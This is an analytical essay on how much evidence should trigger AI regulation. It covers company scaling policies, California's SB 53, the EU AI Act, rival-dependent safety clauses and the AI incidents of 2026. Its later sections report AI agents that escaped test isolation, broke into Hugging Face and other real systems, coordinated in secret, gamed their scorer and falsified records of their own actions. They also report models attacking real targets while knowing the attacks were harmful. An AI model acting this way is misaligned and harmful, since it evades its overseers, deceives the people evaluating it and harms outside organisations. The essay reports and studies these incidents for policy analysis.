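The tobacco case is also a poor argument against a high threshold. By 1965 the evidence against cigarettes was strong enough to meet almost any reasonable standard, so a government that honestly applied a high threshold would have acted. The industry misled people about whether the evidence had reached that standard. Climate change is a closer parallel to AI, because much of the early case for action rested on predictions.

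Misuse of an argument does not refute it. CFC producers had a financial interest in doubt, but many of the scientific gaps they listed were real. The AI debate also involves conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues found that five of the September 2024 paper's seventeen authors had ties to for-profit companies that the paper did not disclose. The authors later added a note that some had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. Readers should have known about these ties, but the ties do not make the argument about highly committal policy weaker or stronger.

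Tran and colleagues looked for signs that AI companies were using evidence to overwhelm regulators, in which case their submissions to government might contain unusually large amounts of it. They extracted the citations from 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed US rules and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and more legal sources. All types of commenter cited both peer-reviewed articles and unreviewed preprints. In contrast, an earlier study of US tobacco rules found that opponents relied more than supporters on sources that were not peer-reviewed or had conflicts of interest.

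This counts against the idea that companies are flooding the public record, but it doesn't cover private lobbying or company-funded research. A company that wants to create doubt also may not need many citations.

Another difference is that tobacco companies hid the danger of their product, whereas several AI developers have published test results suggesting that their models could soon help people make weapons. AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* acknowledges this difference but suggests, cynically, that leaders who stress the danger may want regulators to depend on them as the only people able to control it. The tobacco history is a good reason for outsiders to check companies' claims, including claims that their products are dangerous.

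### What early and late action could cost

The International AI Safety Reports describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may prove unnecessary, but waiting may allow the harm to happen first. An earlier edition warned that if AI abilities improved suddenly, waiting might make it impossible to reduce the harm at all. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues, but it makes no specific policy recommendations, as Inside Privacy notes in *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

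The California report goes further by recommending an approach it calls "trust but verify", in which companies publish information about their systems and independent evaluators check it. It also counts modelling, deliberate attempts to make a system fail, and comparisons with past technologies as evidence, alongside observed harm. Nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode, it argues, to predict reliably that one would do extensive damage. Li, Bommasani and several of their co-authors on the September 2024 paper also worked on this report. The two positions are compatible because the earlier paper demanded strong evidence only for highly committal policies.

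The report uses internet security as an example of how the chance to act can pass. In 1976, researchers were warning that most computer operating systems were hard to secure. In 1988, a student released a program to count the machines on the internet. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5–10% of them within a day. The government prosecuted the student, but many underlying weaknesses remained as the internet became commercial and harder to redesign. Early choices can be hard to change, though stricter rules in 1976 might also have slowed the growth of a very useful network.

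Kolt and colleagues give a theoretical reason to act early. They argue that the cost of adding safeguards to an AI system usually just adds to other costs, whereas a failure that spreads between connected systems can multiply the damage. They would therefore let regulators act on worrying interim results from safety tests. The argument is strongest for AI connected to power grids or financial markets and weak for a system that runs in isolation. It also depends on the restriction being modest, because delaying a technology that speeds up medical research could do growing harm too.

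### Where the camps stand in late 2026

Some writers still want a very high threshold. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults*, would reserve intervention for "proven, empirical risks" from the most advanced systems. He also wants laws to fund data collection on whether they work and to expire unless legislators renew them. Frazier criticizes proposals in Utah and Washington to make companion chatbots remind users, in some cases every hour, that they are using AI. Even an inexpensive rule like this can do harm if nobody checks its effects, because people might learn to ignore more important notices, much as households disconnect a smoke alarm that keeps going off.

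Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, three of the best-known advocates of evidence-based policy, have since set out a fuller position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced a new research organization in November 2026. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and call advanced AI transformative, but they think the speed at which people and organizations change will limit how fast it transforms society. They want to measure progress towards AI that improves itself, to get early warnings. They report that AI has so far done much better on tasks with easily checked answers than on open-ended ones, and that expert reviewers rejected research papers that AI agents had written.

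They criticize people who treat slowing AI progress as the main way to keep society safe, although they accept that slowing change can give society valuable time. They would put more effort into *resilience*, society's ability to withstand harm. Stronger computer security, for example, would help against human hackers even if the feared AI attacks never came.

Despite their disagreements, the camps support some of the same policies. In 2024, Bommasani and colleagues already supported transparency requirements, reporting of harmful incidents and an early warning system, and suggested a registry of capable models. Casper and colleagues list most of the same measures. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would help even if the risk of extinction were negligible. Frazier's proposed expiry dates would make rules easier to reverse. Rules that are cheap, easy to reverse and likely to produce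 information therefore have support from people who otherwise disagree widely.

There is also some agreement on deciding in advance what evidence would justify action. The September 2024 paper called for a "blueprint" that matches possible developments, such as a new capability or a demonstrated harm, to policy responses. Transformer's *What would evidence-based AI policy* compares this to "if-then commitments", under which a developer that finds a specified dangerous ability in a model must add specified safeguards. People who disagree about whether AI will ever have that ability can still agree on what to do if it does. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) similarly recommends setting standards of evidence before testing, where possible, and justifying them by how severe and reversible an error would be and what alternatives exist. Without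 such decisions, disclosure may achieve little, as happened with the results of the nanotube experiments on mice.

The camps still disagree about how much time there will be to respond. Kapoor and colleagues expect organizations to adopt AI slowly, which would let governments watch for harm and adjust. Kolt and colleagues fear that failures could spread quickly through connected systems, in which case much of the harm may be unavoidable by the time the evidence is clear. The camps therefore judge the value of waiting differently, because they disagree about how quickly the preventable share of the loss shrinks.

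Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict AI, whereas strong versions of the precautionary principle put it on the developer. If testers can't show whether a model is safe, Narayanan and Kapoor's approach would allow it on the market, but a strong precautionary rule would not.

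## The triggers written into AI policies and laws

People on both sides of the dispute over AI rules want to decide in advance what evidence would justify action, and several companies and governments have tried to do so in writing. A complete trigger for an AI system has five parts: a way that AI could cause great harm, an ability a model would need to cause it (the *capability threshold*), a test for that ability, a result that requires action, and the action that somebody must then take.

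A trigger can fail because one part is missing. The researchers who injected nanotubes into mice had a feared harm, a test and a clear result, but no agency had said what it would do in response to such a result. AI policies are usually vaguest about which results would trigger action and what that action would be.

### One trigger from start to finish

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has had a written policy on catastrophic risks since September 2023. Its trigger for biological weapons is a useful example because the company has acted on it.

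1. The feared harm is a mass attack by people who could not have made a weapon without help.
2. The capability, as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) words it, is being able to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them.
3. To test for it in 2025, Anthropic gave volunteers up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others could also use a Claude model.
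4. The internet-only group scored 25% on average, and the group using a new model, Claude Opus 4, scored 63%, about two and a half times as much.
5. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a stronger set of protections, which it calls ASL-3.

These protections include classifiers, separate programs that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Other protections make it harder to steal the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy of the model.

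Anthropic said it could not clearly rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the threshold, but did not conclude that it had. It had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model. Anthropic was unsure because the volunteers in the trial wrote much better plans with the model's help, but nobody tested whether they could carry out those plans in a laboratory, where many would-be attackers would probably fail.

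An older version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy a model under the ordinary protections only if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. A model close to a threshold therefore needed the stronger protections even without crossing it.

### When nobody can rule out the danger

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 when it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and operate a computer. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, requires stronger safeguards for a model with "High" biological capability, the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the new system could do this, but treated it as High as a precaution. Its evidence came mostly from tests of knowledge and problem-solving, such as questions about troubleshooting laboratory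 procedures. In February it had already warned that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats.

Both companies put the burden of proof on anyone claiming that a model was safe. The cost-loss rule supports this, because adding filters is a much smaller sacrifice than withholding a model, although filters do block some legitimate questions from biologists. Neither decision showed that the danger was real. The absence of an attack since then does not rule the danger out, because the safeguards may have helped prevent one.

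The "cannot rule out" standard becomes less useful as models improve, since companies may eventually be unable to rule out anything. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out was getting harder (Anthropic, 2026). It called the assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore also published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage people's work, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

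Later that month, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. Earlier versions had listed the controls each level of capability would require. The new one recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that their systems will not cause a catastrophe. Anthropic considered the lists too rigid for dangers that nobody yet understands well. But it acknowledged that developers may disagree about what makes an argument strong, and concluded that outside bodies should ultimately judge.

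### Computing power, capabilities and incidents

Legislators have mostly used computing power to decide which models a law covers, because developers can calculate it before training begins. A common estimate is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. With 20 trillion tokens, it needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵.

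The larger figure exceeds the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may add a smaller model that is just as capable. The threshold therefore determines who must produce the evidence, without establishing whether the model is dangerous. The Commission's power to add smaller models also addresses one of Governor Newsom's objections to SB 1047.

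In September 2025 Newsom signed a lighter law, SB 53, which covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. It sets no capability threshold, so each company sets its own. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to resemble SB 53, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

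A fixed number of operations becomes a worse guide to a model's capability as training methods improve. Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient every year, a rate Anthropic uses as an illustration. After two years, a developer could match a 10²⁶-operation model with a ninth of the computing power, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations. California's law would not cover the new model, and the European presumption would barely cover it. Counting training operations also ignores the computing power a model uses to answer questions, though using more of it can make the model more capable.

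Company policies use measured capability as the trigger for action. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, asks developers to define levels of risk by capability where they can. Developers who sign its safety chapter promise to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable, with a margin for error.

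Capability is more closely related than computing power to the harms people fear, but testers can underestimate it. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting a model try several times and keeping its best answer. The company thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low.

Other duties begin only when something has gone wrong. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours. An incident is usually better evidence than a test score, but it may come too late to prevent the harm it involves, so it is most useful when it is a smaller version of a worse incident that could follow.

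| What sets off the duty | When the developer knows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Before training | Misses efficient models and includes harmless ones |
| Measured capability | During or after training | Tests can miss what a model can do |
| An incident | After a failure | The harm may already have happened |
| Rate of progress | After a trend appears, or earlier by forecast | Hard to measure and to attribute to AI |

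### A threshold met by expectation

The threshold in the last row of the table addresses the fear that AI will speed up AI research so much that people can't keep up with the dangers. Under Anthropic's policy, a model reaches this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company also reaches it if it can "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. Automation, and not just more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for much of the doubling.

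Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' worth of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Meeting the threshold would therefore take an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year. Making every researcher twice as productive would not necessarily be enough, since research also needs computing power and time for experiments.

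OpenAI included a similar trigger in the April 2025 version of its framework. A model would reach the "Critical" level if it cut the time needed for a generation of improvement to a fifth of what it was in 2024, and sustained that pace for several months. Requiring a sustained speed-up makes a false alarm less likely but delays the response.

Anthropic announced on 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's filing for its sale of shares, which attributed the decision to what "we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Anthropic did not base the decision on what it had observed from current models. In a document dated the day before, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not itself meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because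 the announcement was about where the company's research is heading, while the earlier judgment was about a single model.

It makes sense to count expectations because, by the time test scores show that progress has accelerated, the research behind them is already over. Zinner reports that Anthropic had told investors a week earlier that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened. METR, an outside evaluator, considered it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July. Waiting for a measured doubling would repeat the mistake CFC producers made when they proposed waiting for a measured decline in ozone. The US Congress avoided that mistake in 1977 by letting regulators act on effects they could reasonably anticipate.

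But outsiders can check a forecast only if they can see the evidence behind it. Anthropic's filing did not specify which future models the company had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. When a trigger depends on private expectations, a cautious company can act early, but a less cautious one can put off acting by saying that it does not expect anything yet.

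Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. Under its policy, it plans to pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for threats, including threats from the AI systems themselves. It also plans to test its models' behaviour systematically, improve its internal attempts to defeat its own safeguards, and publish reports on this work for outside experts to review. It recommends much more for the industry as a whole, including a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe, but it has not promised to meet that standard by itself. Anthropic acted on weaker evidence than a measured doubling would have provided, but the required response is fairly mild for a danger that its policy describes as a possible route to all the others.

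### How companies loosen their triggers

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to reduce the risks from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. If it couldn't provide the required safeguards, it would have to hold a model back. The new policy keeps that ambition as a set of recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic now says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It also publishes its own safety goals and grades its progress towards them, but these goals are not hard commitments.

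The company described this as a collective action problem. If one developer stopped to add safeguards while others carried on, the careless developers would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the rest. Total risk might then increase. The argument is serious because a pause by one company averts little harm if its rivals soon release equally dangerous models. In that case, the avertable share *e* in the cost-loss rule is small, so the threshold for a pause is high.

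However, the argument depends on rivals being careless and close behind. When Anthropic changed the policy, it acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. A promise to pause is most valuable when it is hard to keep, and Anthropic withdrew this one before anyone could see whether the company would keep it.

Some critics object to the race itself, so restoring the old commitment would address only part of their criticism. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic induces other companies to race by racing to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. He calls even the safety standards Anthropic wants them to copy "woefully inadequate". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but thinks it also gives the company more power to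 raise its rivals' standards.

Companies have also changed their triggers in less visible ways. Anthropic's first policy called for tests that would give warning well before a model became dangerous, with a safety margin of a sixfold increase in scale. In 2024 Anthropic reported that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that margin and that its methods could not predict it with confidence. It also extended the interval between tests from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late. In May 2025, about a week before it first used the ASL-3 protections, it narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered any sophisticated insiders, whereas the old wording had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Some of these changes probably made the rules more realistic, but a company that writes, grades and can revise its own tests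 will be tempted to fix a problem by changing the rule.

### Clauses about rivals

Other companies had already made some of their safeguards depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework said that the company's adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

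Anthropic's policy now approaches the problem from the other direction and lists when it will be stricter.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a model that meets the AI research threshold, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk |
| All competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make that case | Match or exceed their safety, and delay until it does |
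| One competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Anthropic remains free to pause in other situations and promises to "strongly consider" it. But its commitments to delay will rarely apply. The first row requires a clear lead, and Amodei wrote in November 2026 that leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The second row requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so a single careless or secretive one is enough to release Anthropic from the commitment.

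Clauses like these can also reinforce each other. If each company relaxes its safeguards because another has, one company's decision can lower the standard at all of them. As a partial check, Anthropic's policy requires its board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, to explicitly approve any report that relies heavily on the argument that the company's marginal risk is small.

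### The White House accord

A government can solve the problem of rivals by applying the same rule to everyone. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models:

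- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

These are sensible ways to produce evidence, but none of the four layers specifies a test result that would stop a model's release. The accord also creates no legal requirements. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

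### Proposed speed limits

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from earlier in 2026, Amodei explains that Anthropic at first supported only transparency laws, such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because nobody knew what form the risks would take. Laws written too early, he says, might have imposed useless paperwork and missed the real dangers. By 2026 he considered the evidence strong enough for binding rules, particularly because new models could find and exploit software weaknesses so well. He proposed that independent testers examine every model above a certain level of computing power, and that the government be able to block its release. He still advised against stricter measures for dangers that had not yet emerged.

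His position soon changed. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for companies to slow the pace at which they improve their models, partly because progress had accelerated since the summer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, then set out five principles for a US law in November. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarizes them:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
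- Government or licensed testers would examine models and could block both releases and internal training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like that of employees, much as bank supervisors do.
- Companies would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- Companies could not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

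Embedded evaluators can see results that a company might leave out of a report, which addresses a weakness of every trigger based on a company's own tests. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with some. Their value will depend partly on what they are allowed to publish, as METR's experience with redactions shows.

The waiting period needs much less evidence than the other triggers, because it requires showing only that a model is significantly more capable than earlier ones, not that it is dangerous. The waiting period is meant to give people time to examine a new model before it speeds up work on its successor. It resembles Koh and Sanguanmoo's proposed limits on scaling up a technology.

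Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted one of only 14, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company may later extend this experimental period, during which it can still use a new model for safety and security work. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the offer hopelessly inadequate and imagines self-improvement continuing through six more generations of Claude. Over six generations, 14-day waits would add up to 12 weeks, and waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to between 12 and 18 months. The actual delay would be shorter, because researchers can keep working with the previous model during each wait.

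Anthropic has taken other steps that require more sacrifice. It postponed the first stage of training its next models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve their security and behaviour. It also paused general releases of new frontier models until its classifiers for detecting misuse improve (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Amodei said that no safety or security incident had caused the training delay. These decisions weaken the February argument somewhat, since they show that a leading company can slow down for a few weeks without waiting for its rivals, though not that it could withstand stopping for a year.

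### Which rules bind anyone

| Text | Evidence that sets off a duty | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ training operations, unless the developer shows that its model is an exception; or a Commission decision | Binding |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer's own assessment of risk, with a safety margin | Voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act |
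| SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, then thresholds the company sets; or an incident | Binding |
| RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | Binding from 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks | The company's judgement that a model has reached a threshold or may have | Voluntary, apart from what SB 53 enforces |
| White House accord | Training or deploying a frontier model | None |
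| Amodei's five principles | Test results, capability thresholds, or a significantly more capable model | None, unless Congress adopts them |

The binding laws mostly require companies to assess risks, report them and keep their own promises. SB 53 lets California enforce a company's published framework, but the company may change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic handles SB 53 in a separate compliance document, so California cannot necessarily enforce the promises in the company's main policy.

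The penalties differ greatly. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company subject to the law's main duties. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can restrict a model or order it withdrawn from the market.

A federal law could weaken these rules by overriding the states. Amodei wants it to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could be stricter (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. Mowshowitz agrees on both points but thinks that liability can't ensure safety by itself because companies' incentives don't match the public's.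 Liability is also inadequate for the largest risks because no company could pay for the damage afterwards.

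## The AI warning signs so far and what followed them

In 2026, AI models broke into real companies' systems during testing, and an outside team estimated how much AI is speeding up the development of better AI. Until then, people had argued about both dangers mostly in theory. The table lists the main signs in the order they became public.

| Sign | Made public | Outside check | First response by the developer or tester | Delay |
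|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview can exploit serious software flaws | 7 April | Epoch AI, June | Anthropic restricts access | None; the model was unreleased |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 16 July | METR and Redwood Research, 26 August | OpenAI tightens control of its research systems | Within 10 days of the break-in |
| Agents attack real targets in other organizations' tests | From 30 July | Little | The UK's testers pause their riskiest tests | Weeks |
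| Anthropic's models improve about twice as fast as before | 5 November | METR made the estimate | Anthropic says it has met its own threshold | 5 days |

### A model Anthropic would not sell

On 7 April, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. The company gave the model only to selected organizations, so that they could secure their own software. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that the news prompted the Trump administration to take on an unprecedented role as the industry's gatekeeper.

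A company that calls its product too dangerous to sell also gets a lot of publicity. Epoch AI checked the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. These findings partly confirmed Anthropic's warning within about two months.

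By then the restriction was nearly over. On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Like the biologists who paused their own experiments in 1974, the company could impose the restriction at once because it controlled the work and had not yet started selling the product.

### The July break-in

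On 16 July, Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers (Cyber Daily, *OpenAI addresses AI agent-driven Hugging Face cyber incident*, 2026). Five days later, OpenAI said the system was its own.

OpenAI (2026) explained that it had been testing the hacking ability of several of its models internally, with the usual safeguards switched off to measure the most they could do. The models were not supposed to have direct access to the internet, but they gained it and searched for information that would help them cheat. They also entered four accounts on four other services. Fortune (2026) reported that Modal Labs, another technology company, said an OpenAI agent had accessed its systems too.

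Two researchers from METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, then spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment, and OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. They published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 1,200 agents meant to work separately had found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

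Many of these agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake. They aimed to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway, and some risked failing their own task to gather information for the others. At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' data showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions. Agents falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, all on a small scale. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents aimed to fool the scorer, not people. But only a handful of the 1,200 considered alerting OpenAI, and none did, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

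The investigation considerably changed the public account of the incident. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) notes that earlier reports had suggested one or two agents were responsible. OpenAI had also said that the models were trying to get the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Anyone who judged the incident in July therefore relied on a description that was wrong about its size and partly wrong about its motive.

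OpenAI had tightened its research systems by 21 July, accepting that this would slow its research. It also deactivated and encrypted the model that had mainly driven the attack. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes that model as an internal prototype never intended for release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause training its models.

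### Similar incidents elsewhere

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) explains that the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic still judged the behaviour to be misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

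In July, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, agents took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its highest-risk security tests and resumed most of its testing around 1 October, after restricting internet access and starting to monitor tests as they ran (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

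AISI then replayed the scenario and told the model, Claude Mythos 5, that its target was a real and unrelated person. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that this did not make the model attack less often, although when asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. That makes it hard to explain the attacks as simple confusion about whether the target was real.

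### An estimate of how fast AI is speeding up AI

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

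The published calculation uses an index of Anthropic's test scores, and its result depends on which models and methods the analyst chooses.

| Calculation | Speed compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more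 in late 2025.

To double the overall pace of progress, AI has to make researchers much more than twice as fast. In Anthropic's illustration, doubled progress means an 81-fold gain in a year. If computing power still only triples, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient instead of three times, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what that requires of researchers. Suppose that their labour and the computing power available for experiments matter equally:

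speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

Tripling the speed of progress with the same computing power takes nine times as much labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times as much labour, then raises the estimate to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff report that AI makes them about 12 times as productive.

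That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Cotra calls the figure of ten very uncertain, and people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a METR trial in early 2025, software developers took 19% longer with AI. METR tried to repeat the study and found some signs of a speed-up, but it had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who took part. It also could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. METR (2026) therefore called the new data very weak evidence about the size of any speed-up.

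### Marketing, engineering failures or warnings?

Sceptics can explain much of this without assuming a new kind of danger. OpenAI had switched off safeguards and set impossible tasks, and Anthropic had left a connection open. OpenAI described its models as "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal. On this reading, the companies ran badly designed tests in poorly isolated environments and should isolate them better. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

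While the attack was growing, 533 agents were active on the message board, and more than 90% of them quickly joined the attack, even though agents recognized that it was unethical and outside their task. The engineering mistakes explain how the agents reached the internet, but not why they joined. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security alone will prevent similar incidents. The sceptics are right that these incidents don't show that a model could cause a catastrophe, but the incidents are evidence of how some models behave when they get the chance.

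People suspect marketing most when a company reports on itself. On the forum LessWrong, a contributor called wunan did not believe an Anthropic report in which heavy users of its AI said they had become two or three times as productive. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November, shortly before it disclosed its training delay, and investors may like to hear that a company's technology is advancing fast.

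But some of the evidence suggests that these disclosures were not meant to impress people. Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, was the first to make it public, and the attack embarrassed OpenAI. In August, Anthropic made the less impressive claim in public. It said that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its progress, while a private version of the same report said it was plausible that it had (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

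### Requests, promises and restrictions

In July, employees of leading AI companies began signing a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", which urges the US government to support an international framework that could slow AI development. More than 1,200 people signed it, and OpenAI helped shape the wording. The signatories said no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure".

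Anthropic had given much the same reason in February for dropping its promise to pause even if others did not. A petition does not remove that pressure, but it shows governments that many of the people building the technology would accept a common rule.

Amodei called for slower progress on 12 September, mainly because of the Hugging Face attack and the acceleration. He predicted that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is one person's forecast, and he has a commercial interest in the rules, but because it has a date, people can check whether models have acquired those abilities by September 2027.

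The essay proposes three steps: independent evaluators inside every leading company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Altman had already said in July that pacing was in everyone's interest, and the White House accord later that September recommended similar checks. The White House also took steps that month to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

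| Response | Date | What it restricted | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
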